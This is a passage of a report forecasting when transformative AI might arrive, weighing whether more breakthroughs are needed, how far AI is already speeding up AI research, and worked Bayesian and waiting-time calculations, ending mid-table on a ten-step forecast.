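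AI's mathematical results since then have made this out of date. For example, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture that a square grid is essentially the best way to arrange points in a plane to get the most pairs exactly one unit apart. Toby Ord, who studies AI governance at Oxford, discussed this result in a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. He was impressed that the model had used a structure from an area of mathematics nobody had connected with the problem, but he thought the step would have been fairly natural for someone who happened to know both areas.

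Benson-Tilsen had predicted that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't come up on their own with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less. If important proofs count as insightful science, the prediction about science already looks wrong for mathematics. The prediction about concepts is harder to judge, since a proof can introduce a useful concept that mathematicians take years to adopt. The prediction about data has held up better. Ord said in the 80,000 Hours interview that deep learning's need for so many examples "hasn't gotten much better".

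Demski had hoped for more on that point. He cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a child hears, and said that some of these models had reached the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen responded that this is a much worse model. Demski replied that the teams had small budgets, and that he would once have thought even this result impossible. The results weaken the case for a fundamental barrier, but a model at the level of GPT-2 is far less capable than one that learns a profession from a few shelves of books.

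A sceptical commenter on the dialogue thought that poor agency was better evidence than poor creativity. At the time, Claude made terrible decisions when running a vending machine business and couldn't finish Pokémon. The commenter would change their mind if models could do realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yet in July 2026, Ord still gave vending machines and cafés as examples of businesses that AI couldn't run properly. Getting better at long software tasks evidently doesn't give models every other kind of agency.

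### Ord on small adjustments and rare ideas

Ord asks whether AI research is now mostly "hill climbing", in which researchers make a small change, see whether the system improves, and keep going in whichever direction works. AI could probably do much of this work itself, because the work needs little insight and the results are easy to measure. Progress might then become very fast.

The alternative is that AI still needs the kind of idea that the whole field produces perhaps once a decade. Ord gives two examples in the 80,000 Hours interview. One is connectionism, the idea that intelligence could come from many simple linked units instead of rules of logic. The other is the idea that understanding something amounts to being able to compress it. He thought it was unclear whether current AI could come up with ideas like these. At one a decade, the median wait for a single missing idea is about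 seven years, and in some cases more than one idea would be missing.

Ord doesn't choose between these possibilities. He can't rule out transformative AI within nine months, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance. His reasons for thinking that it could take much longer are mostly about how little the available data can say:

- AI goes from failing a test to nearly perfect scores again and again, but nobody knows how many more tests there will be. Ord used to think it was about one, and now wonders whether it could be ten.
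- Even if the length of tasks that AI can do keeps growing on trend, nobody knows what length would amount to AGI.
- Compute has grown quickly partly because companies spent more and chip factories switched capacity from phones to AI. Neither can go on for long, so he expects slower growth from about 2030.
- Models have already learned from most books and scientific papers, and another year's worth adds little.
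- To learn to run a café through reasoning training, a system might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first.

His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a hundred. He defines it as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the pace of science and technology. That is closer to superintelligence than this report's definition, which alone should make his dates somewhat later.

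Mathematics illustrates how work could remain after AI passes a test that seems final. Ord imagines a machine that can settle any mathematical statement in a microsecond. If it worked through all possible statements, the stars would burn out before it got to Erdős's conjecture. Somebody would still have to choose interesting questions and invent the theories needed to ask some of them, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. Ord told 80,000 Hours that AI hadn't shown it could invent a theory like that, although he thought it might be able to soon.

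This is a reasonable guess about what creative research requires, but transformative AI may not require creative research. Like concept formation, once-a-decade ideas matter most to forecasters who expect the transformation to come through science, or who think the models' remaining weaknesses come from a deep flaw in the method.

### Byrnes's brain-like alternative

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, does think there is a deep flaw. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says he doesn't expect language models to scale to superintelligence. He expects it to come from a very different approach that he calls "brain-like AGI". Shapira's summary in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* is that Byrnes thinks language models will level off before they become truly dangerous, and that the next generation of AI will use actor-critic reinforcement learning. In this method, one part of the system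 chooses what to do and another learns to predict how well things will turn out. The difference between the prediction and the result trains both parts.

Actor-critic methods are decades old, so what Byrnes thinks is missing must be a way to build a whole mind around one that keeps learning throughout its life. He thinks superintelligence almost certainly needs at least one more breakthrough, but one could be enough.

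The main reply is that a much more powerful method would make so much money that somebody would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have built them years earlier. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases and a redesigned baseball bat that caught on in 2025. They show that obvious improvements can go unnoticed, but far fewer people were looking for them than are now looking for better AI. However, most AI researchers are improving language models, so the number looking for a replacement may be small.

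The brain shows that a general learner can manage with far less data than a language model, but this doesn't mean language models will fail, because there may be more than one way to reach the same ability. To show that they will fail, Byrnes needs evidence that they are levelling off, and they have kept improving at software and mathematics since he wrote.

One critic in the discussion of his essay gave a 65% chance that language models would turn out to have been the main route, if AGI arrives before 2035. Forecasters shouldn't use a figure like this as the chance that no breakthrough is still needed, because it covers only cases in which progress was fast. Suppose there is a 20% chance that no breakthrough is needed, and AGI arrives before 2035 in 70% of those cases but only 35% of the others. The chance that no breakthrough is needed then rises to a third among the cases where AGI arrives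 before 2035. The critic also counted further training on long tasks as part of the language model route, and some of that training might need a breakthrough.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes complains that other forecasters agree, if asked directly, that AI methods might change in important ways before superintelligence, but answer every other question about the future as if the methods won't change. In effect, they give the no-breakthrough route a probability near 100% without having decided to.

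### What researchers and company leaders say

The most direct survey is in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The panel asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely.

This doesn't mean that researchers put the chance at 24%. If everyone in the 76% meant about 10%, and everyone else meant about 60%, the average would be 22%, but other interpretations of their answers would give quite different averages. Some respondents may also have taken "scaling up" to mean larger models alone, without the small improvements that the no-breakthrough route allows. About two thirds of the respondents worked at universities, people chose whether to take part, and most of the evidence from reasoning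 models came after the survey. Still, the survey is good evidence that only a minority of researchers believed in the no-breakthrough route in early 2025.

Ord mentions to 80,000 Hours an older survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which covered more than 2,000 people who had presented work at major machine learning conferences. Its 80% range for human-level AI ran from about four years to more than a century. We would expect such a wide range if respondents thought human-level AI might need no more breakthroughs or might need many, but a survey about dates can't show which methods they had in mind.

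The heads of AI companies have contradicted each other more openly. In a January 2025 blog post, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, predicted a return to an age of research in an interview ten months later. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI, because models still generalize far worse than people. He expected it would take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

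Both have something to gain from their claims. Altman needed investors to pay for enormous data centres, and Sutskever was asking them to back a much smaller company on the strength of its ideas. Their claims are also less opposed than they sound. OpenAI could know how to build AGI by some definitions and still need a new idea to build AI that transforms the economy. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he wouldn't call current models AGI but couldn't prove that somebody who did was obviously wrong. Sutskever also expected existing methods to keep improving for a while.

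Experts' impressions can also change quickly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. No new idea on the scale of the transformer appeared in between. If ordinary improvements can change an expert's mind that much, a single statement from either side deserves little weight.

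### Evidence that should change the estimate

Benson-Tilsen describes a mistake that he calls the "missing update". When AI does something impressive, people conclude that it must be more intelligent than they thought. They should also consider that the task may need less general intelligence than they thought. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If $Z$ means that nothing is missing and $E$ is some new evidence, then

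$$\frac{P(Z \mid E)}{P(\text{not } Z \mid E)} = \frac{P(Z)}{P(\text{not } Z)} \times \frac{P(E \mid Z)}{P(E \mid \text{not } Z)}.$$

Evidence supports the view that no breakthrough is still needed only to the extent that it is more likely if nothing is missing than if something is. Success at conversation, chess and Go once looked like a sign that human-level AI was close, but AI mastered all three while still lacking important abilities. Another success of the same kind should therefore only slightly raise the estimated probability that nothing is missing.

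The most informative evidence is probably about messy work, the long, loosely defined tasks listed earlier as one of the gaps. Wiblin describes attempts to measure progress on these tasks with simulated vending machines, events organized by groups of AI agents, and a real café and shop managed by AI.

The gap could close without a breakthrough in at least two ways. Skills that models learn on checkable tasks might carry over to messy ones, as the habit of checking their own work already has to some extent. Companies could also pay people to grade long pieces of messy work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin mentions to Ord one estimate that this might only double the cost of a training run. If companies seriously tried both and neither helped much, that would be good evidence that a breakthrough is still needed.

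The table starts from a 20% chance that nothing is missing and applies Bayes' rule to five possible developments, one at a time. The probabilities in the middle columns are illustrative guesses.

| Development in the next few years | Chance if nothing is missing | Chance if something is missing | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves another famous conjecture | 95% | 85% | 22% |
| AI invents theories that researchers adopt | 50% | 15% | 45% |
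| AI runs ordinary small businesses well without special training | 60% | 20% | 43% |
| Ten times more compute leaves the gap on messy work as wide as before | 20% | 50% | 9% |
| Growth in compute slows around 2030, and transformative AI hasn't arrived | 40% | 90% | 10% |

Forecasters shouldn't simply multiply these updates, because the developments overlap. For example, AI that invents good theories is probably also better at running a business.

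As a starting point in late 2026, any probability from about 15% to 35% that no further breakthrough is needed seems defensible. A lower figure is hard to reconcile with how many gaps on the older lists closed through scaling alone, and with how much software agents have improved since the 2025 dialogue. A much higher figure would require explaining how present methods will learn messy work and retain what they learn, and so far there are only plausible suggestions.

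The arrival of a breakthrough also raises the chance that nothing more is missing. In the worked example with linked judgements, there was a 12% chance that no breakthroughs were needed and a 21% chance that exactly one was. Suppose a new idea then solves continual learning, and it is clear that nothing less would have worked. At least one breakthrough was therefore needed, so the chance that it was the only one is 21% out of the remaining 88%, or about 24%. If a company instead solved continual learning with a few adjustments to known methods, the estimate would also rise, because a gap that had seemed to need a breakthrough would have turned out not to need one.

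## Allowing for AI that does AI research

All the rates so far come from a time when people did nearly all AI research. AI systems now write much of the code, run experiments and prove theorems. If they also speed up breakthroughs, a forecast based on the old rates will give too late a date.

Suppose researchers properly test $n$ ideas a year and each has a chance $q$ of being a breakthrough, so that breakthroughs arrive at a rate of $\lambda = nq$ a year. AI could raise $n$ by speeding up coding and experiments, and $q$ by supplying better ideas. If it doubled $n$ and raised $q$ by half, the rate would triple and the average wait for three breakthroughs would fall from fifteen years to five.

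### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 8 days for the first part and 20 for the second, so research goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time at all, the project would still need 20 days, so it could never go more than five times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster,

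$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

The part of the work that stays at its old speed soon becomes the main limit on the overall speed-up. Making the other 80% a hundred times faster instead of ten raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Cutting the unchanged part from 20% to 10%, with the rest still only ten times faster, raises it from 3.6 to 5.3.

Anthropic has already had this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of the code.

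The ceiling of five can rise, though. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. Researchers can also change how they work. If experiments become easy to run, they can run ten instead of spending a week deciding which one to run. The Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that allows this kind of swap, gives a speed-up of $10^{0.8}$, or about 6.3, in the same example. But faster coding doesn't remove the three-month wait for a large training run.

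There is good evidence that AI can do the experimental part. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less solved the test fifteen months later. This ability should raise $n$, but the test gives little evidence about $q$, because the papers supply the ideas.

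### What the companies have measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

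By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

These figures don't directly give a speed-up. If the 26% took no time and everything else went at its old pace, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times faster, so any larger gain has to come from work that people and Claude share. Claude models also did the rating. And a count of tasks doesn't measure their importance, since choosing a research direction may be a tiny share of the work and still determine most of $q$.

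METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed-up. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

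METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, used METR's figures to estimate that AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times faster. It took roughly 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's figures and added that to one. Because the estimate is derived from METR's figures, it can't make them more certain. The result surprised the forecasters, who brought their dates forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by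 November. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

One reason for surprise is how much faster the researchers would have to be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

- Capabilities grow through better methods and through more training compute. If each normally contributes half, doubling total growth without extra compute requires methods to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times.
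- Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may need to be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speedup, about twelvefold. But Amdahl's law makes a tenfold speedup very hard to reach. If AI made most research work twenty times faster, research as a whole would be ten times faster only if no more than about 5% of the work stayed at the old speed. That is hard to reconcile with a company where people still review the code.

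Extra compute for experiments may explain part of the gap. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but training compute is only part of what a laboratory uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute to test their ideas. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If labour alone becomes four times as productive, progress goes 2.1 times faster, but if research compute also quadruples, progress goes four times faster. Allowing for this would bring AI's share of the acceleration below half and reduce the 1.7 to under about 1.5. However, the argument infers the extra compute from Anthropic's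 incentives, and the company may not have been able to get that many chips.

Google DeepMind's evidence points to a smaller effect. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) covers a report in which the company found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index rose at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company attributed the result to more compute and organizational investment.

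The following month, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) defines the term broadly, as AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. By that definition, AI could be a major factor in faster releases without making capabilities grow any faster over a year. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, although things can change quickly, as when Claude's share of the work at Anthropic went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

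Even a reliable figure for overall progress wouldn't be enough to estimate how often breakthroughs arrive. A capability index rises with every small improvement, and AI is best placed to find small improvements with quick, clear results. AI might double the growth of the index without shortening the wait for continual learning. In that case, the forecast should apply the speed-up to the no-breakthrough route, which would become faster and more likely to succeed before money or chips run short.

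### Two proofs as a test of originality

Mathematics is a better test of whether AI can supply new ideas. An AI can't have copied the proof of an open conjecture from its training data, and a computer can check whether the proof is right.

In 2002, Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles where each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some solution satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where the best solution satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles where no solution satisfies more than a few. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. If the conjecture is true, then for many practical optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is also NP-hard.

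Proofs of this kind usually depend on a construction that turns a problem already known to be hard into the new kind of puzzle. Finding one that works is the creative part. OpenAI released an AI proof in October 2026. Few people would be better at recognizing a reused idea in it than Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Moshkovitz said the proof uses a completely new construction.

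The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It also settles the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The proof is new, since generations of mathematicians had looked for one and failed, but it was joint work. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

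So the Unique Games proof is the better evidence that AI can have an original idea. The Riemann proof shows what an expert and an AI can do together, which may be almost as important for a forecaster, because an AI that needs an expert to guide it still raises $q$ for every expert who has access to it.

The view that AI only recombines known ideas is much harder to defend after the Unique Games proof, unless "recombining" covers anything that starts from existing mathematics, in which case people only recombine ideas too. The Erdős proof had left room for this view, since Toby Ord thought its main step fairly natural. Even an AI that could only recombine known ideas might have found the transformer, which was built largely from known parts.

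A narrower doubt remains about whether AI can notice which questions are worth asking. Neither proof shows that it can, because people chose both problems and stated them precisely long before AI solved them. In AI research, finding the right question can be most of the difficulty, and nobody has stated the problem of continual learning as precisely as Khot stated the conjecture.

### Ideas without a proof checker

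Both proofs were written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified the Riemann proof the day after its release. The transformer's value, by contrast, became clear only after three years and a very large training run.

With an automatic proof checker, an AI can try thousands of approaches to a theorem and discard the failures, losing nothing but computing time. In AI research, a small experiment is only a rough guide to how well an idea will work at full scale, and the full-scale test is expensive.

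Suppose one idea in a thousand is a breakthrough, and small experiments pass 80% of breakthroughs and 5% of other ideas. Of a thousand ideas, about 51 pass, and there is an 80% chance that the breakthrough is among them. A laboratory that can run ten large tests a year needs about five years to test them all.

If AI produces ten times as many ideas of the same quality, the laboratory still runs ten large tests a year, so breakthroughs arrive no faster and the queue gets longer. If instead the AI's ideas are twice as likely to be good, the rate of breakthroughs nearly doubles. Better small experiments would help even more. If they wrongly passed only 1% of the poor ideas, about eleven ideas would be left, and the laboratory could test them all in just over a year.

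These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a large number of AI-generated ideas could do little for AI research while transforming mathematics. How far the analogy fails depends on the idea. A method for reducing training compute is fairly easy to check, because researchers can measure the savings. An idea for continual learning is harder to check, since it might take months of use to show that a system keeps learning without losing what it had already learned.

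### Can research labour replace compute?

If most ideas needed enormous experiments, faster researchers would soon be waiting for chips. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 innovations in the initial training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the total compute used to develop each one and the computing power of the hardware used. (Peter Barnett is not the Matthew Barnett who debated Ege Erdil.)

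Half of the innovations would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This suggests that AI researchers could find many useful ideas without much more compute.

The other half of the innovations, which used significant compute, may have contributed most of the progress, but a plain count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a major idea. The catalogue covers initial training, so it leaves out reasoning training. Barnett also found that compute requirements doubled every year among the innovations that used significant amounts. The remaining ideas may need bigger experiments, or researchers may have used more compute only because they had it. In the first case, an idea five years from now would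 need 32 times as much compute as one today, and AI that sped up the search would reach those requirements sooner.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked the question more directly. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If labour $L$ and compute $K$ start out equally important, the usual formula for research output is

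$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

The table shows what happens if AI supplies ten times as much labour while compute stays the same. The last column applies the speed-up to the base case of three breakthroughs at 0.2 a year.

| $\sigma$ | Speed-up from 10 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour | Average wait for three |
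|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 8.3 years |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit | 4.7 years |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit | 3.5 years |

When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with half the work sped up. When $\sigma$ is 0, labour and compute work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses, so extra researchers achieve nothing.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from two versions of their model. In the first, labour and compute were strong substitutes, so AI researchers could speed up progress a great deal without more chips. In the second, which accounted for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments at the scale of the largest current models, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, $\sigma$, was close to zero. If a laboratory has ten times as much compute but each such experiment needs ten times as much, it can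 run no more of them than before.

Which version is right depends on whether important ideas need experiments at the largest scale, and the historical evidence is mixed. Half of the innovations Barnett studied didn't need much compute, but transformers showed their full advantage over LSTMs only in large training runs. Whitfill and Wu also had limited data on wages and research compute. No laboratory has had anything close to a tenfold increase in labour while its compute stayed fixed, so applying even a precise estimate of $\sigma$ to that case would mean extrapolating far beyond the conditions it came from.

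AI systems that do research also need chips to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for running AI, for experiments and for training as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among these uses. If $\sigma$ is near zero, moving half of its experiment chips to running more AI researchers halves its progress.

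### Applying a speed-up to the remaining breakthroughs

The table's waits assume that the next three breakthroughs are no harder than the last ones. In the earlier example, each breakthrough takes 3.7 times as much effort as the one before, and effort grows 30% a year. A sudden tenfold gain in research productivity would then cut the wait for three breakthroughs from 15 years to about 6.8, rather than to 1.5, and a doubling would cut it only to 12.4. A single jump mostly lets researchers reach the harder problems sooner, so AI has to keep getting better at research to keep the rate of breakthroughs high.

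For late 2026, multiplying the historical rate by 1 to 2 seems reasonable. A multiplier of 1 is right if AI has mainly sped up small improvements, which is consistent with Google DeepMind's steady index. A multiplier of 2 assumes that METR's central estimate is correct and that breakthroughs have sped up as much as everything else. If three breakthroughs are needed, the chance of getting them all within five years is 8% with a multiplier of 1 and 32% with a multiplier of 2. The multiplier could rise well above 2 if AI starts to supply the ideas as well, so forecasters should let it grow in some scenarios.

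Forecasters also need to check which years they used to estimate the rate of breakthroughs. A rate based on 2010 to 2024 includes almost no help from AI, but one based on the past two years already includes some, so doubling it to allow for AI's help would count some of that help twice.

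## A complete forecast, and how to check it

A full forecast needs a spread of possible remaining counts, an arrival rate, and an allowance for the engineering that turns the last idea into transformative AI. These inputs, for a forecast made in December 2026, are illustrative:

- The chances of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 missing breakthroughs are 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%.
- Breakthroughs arrive in sequence at 0.3 a year. This is the 0.2 of the base case, raised by half because AI now helps with research.
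- Two years of engineering follow the last idea. If no idea is missing, the two years start now.

### Working out the dates

The end of 2030 is four years away. Engineering takes two of those years, so any missing ideas have to arrive by the end of 2028. At 0.3 a year, the expected number of breakthroughs in two years is 0.6. The waiting-time formula then gives a 45.1% chance of at least one, 12.2% of at least two and 0.3% of at least four. Weighting these by the chance of each count gives

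$$0.30(1) + 0.25(0.451) + 0.20(0.122) + 0.15(0.003) + 0.10(0) \approx 0.44.$$

For 2035 and 2040 the ideas have seven and twelve years to arrive, so the expected numbers are 2.1 and 3.6.

| Missing breakthroughs | Chance of this count | Success by end of 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 88% | 97% |
| 2 | 20% | 12% | 62% | 87% |
| 4 | 15% | 0.3% | 16% | 48% |
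| 8 | 10% | 0% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Weighted total | | 44% | 67% | 79% |

The median date is the end of 2031, and the middle 80% of outcomes runs from the end of 2028 to early 2049. A forecaster who used only the average number of breakthroughs still needed, about two, would get a 12% chance of transformative AI by 2030 instead of 44%.

The crudest assumption in this forecast is that engineering always takes two years. It puts the whole 30% for the no-breakthrough route on a single day at the end of 2028, though scaling might take one year or eight. If it took more than four years in half of the no-breakthrough cases, the 2030 figure would be 29%.

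### Which inputs matter most

| Change to the inputs | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 67% | 79% |
| Rate of 0.15 a year | 37% | 52% | 63% |
| Rate of 0.6 a year | 55% | 83% | 93% |
| 10% chance that nothing is missing | 28% | 57% | 73% |
| 60% chance that nothing is missing | 68% | 81% | 88% |
| One year of engineering | 50% | 70% | 81% |
| Three years of engineering | 37% | 63% | 77% |
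| Twenty missing ideas in place of eight | 44% | 67% | 79% |

(When the chance that nothing is missing changes, the other chances keep their proportions.)

The 2030 forecast depends most on the chance that no further breakthroughs are needed. Moving that chance between 10% and 60% shifts the forecast by 40 percentage points, while halving or doubling the rate of breakthroughs shifts it by 18. For 2040, the rate matters more, because the field would have completed most of the short lists of breakthroughs by then, and the forecast depends on how fast it gets through the longer ones.

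The comparison depends on how wide a range each input gets. Varying the figure for the no-breakthrough route from 15% to 35%, the range that seemed defensible earlier, moves the 2030 figure only from 32% to 48%. Varying the rate from 0.1 to 0.7 a year, the range people have estimated from memory, moves it from 35% to 58%. But a lower rate usually goes with a shorter list of missing ideas, which cancels part of the difference.

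It's also more practical to put the effort into the no-breakthrough route, at least for dates around 2030, because new evidence about it arrives every few months, each time someone tests a new model on messy work. The rate of breakthroughs takes longer to check, since at 0.3 a year, four years would bring only about one.

### Letting the rate rise

If AI takes over more of the research, the rate may keep climbing. If it starts at 0.3 breakthroughs a year and grows continuously at 20% a year, the expected number after $s$ years is $1.5(e^{0.2s} - 1)$, which is 0.74 after two years, 4.6 after seven and 15 after twelve.

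| Rate | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.3 | 44% | 67% | 79% |
| Growing 20% a year | 47% | 85% | Over 99% |
| Equal chances of each | 45% | 76% | 90% |

As before, growth mostly changes the later dates, and the figure for 2040 is hard to believe. It requires the rate to reach 3.3 breakthroughs a year by the end of 2038, which is more than most published lists contain for a whole decade. The last row is a better forecast because it allows for growth stalling. A forecaster who thinks a stall is likely could give the constant rate more weight.

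### Updating when something happens

Suppose that early in 2027 a company solves continual learning by adjusting known methods. If no ideas were missing, continual learning certainly needed no breakthrough. If exactly one was missing, there was perhaps an even chance that it was for continual learning. The more ideas were missing, the more likely it is that one of them was for continual learning. Bayes' rule multiplies the old chance of each number of missing ideas by the chance that, given that number, continual learning needed no breakthrough. Dividing each product by their total, 0.535, gives the new chance.

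| Missing breakthroughs | Chance before | Chance that continual learning needed none | Product | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 100% | 0.300 | 56% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 0.125 | 23% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 0.070 | 13% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 0.030 | 6% |
| 8 | 10% | 10% | 0.010 | 2% |

The chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 rises from 44% to 68%. (The calculation assumes that where ordinary work was enough, it was equally likely to succeed this soon in every row, so that factor cancels.)

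Something a little like this happened in late 2025. Wiblin recalls that AI agents suddenly became useful for large programming projects, although he could see no progress on supposed obstacles such as continual learning and world models. The best explanation he has heard is more scaling and more reinforcement learning. The obstacles remained unsolved, so this is weaker evidence than the example, but it suggests that at least some of them mattered less than people thought.

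Suppose continual learning instead takes a real breakthrough. That rules out a count of zero, and every other count falls by one. The chances become 36% for none left, 29% for one, 21% for three and 14% for seven, and the 2030 figure rises only to 49%.

The breakthrough may also expose a new gap. If the new gap has a 40% chance of needing an idea of its own, the 2030 figure drops to 37%, lower than before the breakthrough. But a forecaster who had already allowed for unlisted gaps should move the new one from the unlisted part of the estimate to the listed part, and raise the total only if new gaps are turning up faster than expected.

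When years pass with neither a breakthrough nor transformative AI, two estimates should fall. Suppose nothing has happened by the end of 2030. Read literally, the forecast had present methods producing transformative AI by 2028, so the no-breakthrough route would be ruled out. A more sensible reading allows, say, a 20% chance that the route, if it works, is running late. At 0.3 breakthroughs a year, the chance of none in four years is 30%, so the long lists have also lost some support, and the chance that nothing is missing falls only from 30% to 22%. If the late cases would all succeed within another four years, the chance of transformative AI in that time is 37%.

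The rate should come down too. If we give the 0.3 as much weight as a record of three breakthroughs in ten years, four years without a breakthrough make it three in fourteen, or 0.21. That lowers the 37% to about 33%. Two years without one would justify a much smaller change, because there is a 55% chance of that even if the rate really is 0.3.

All of these updates depend on whether people call an advance a breakthrough, which is easy to fudge in hindsight, so forecasters should write down beforehand what would count. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends that governments set observable triggers for rethinking their plans. Its examples include AI that completes several-week software projects without help and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on the assumptions behind the later dates.

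### A forecast that multiplies ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made a quite different calculation in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They listed ten steps that must all succeed and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
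| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for one person's work | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% |
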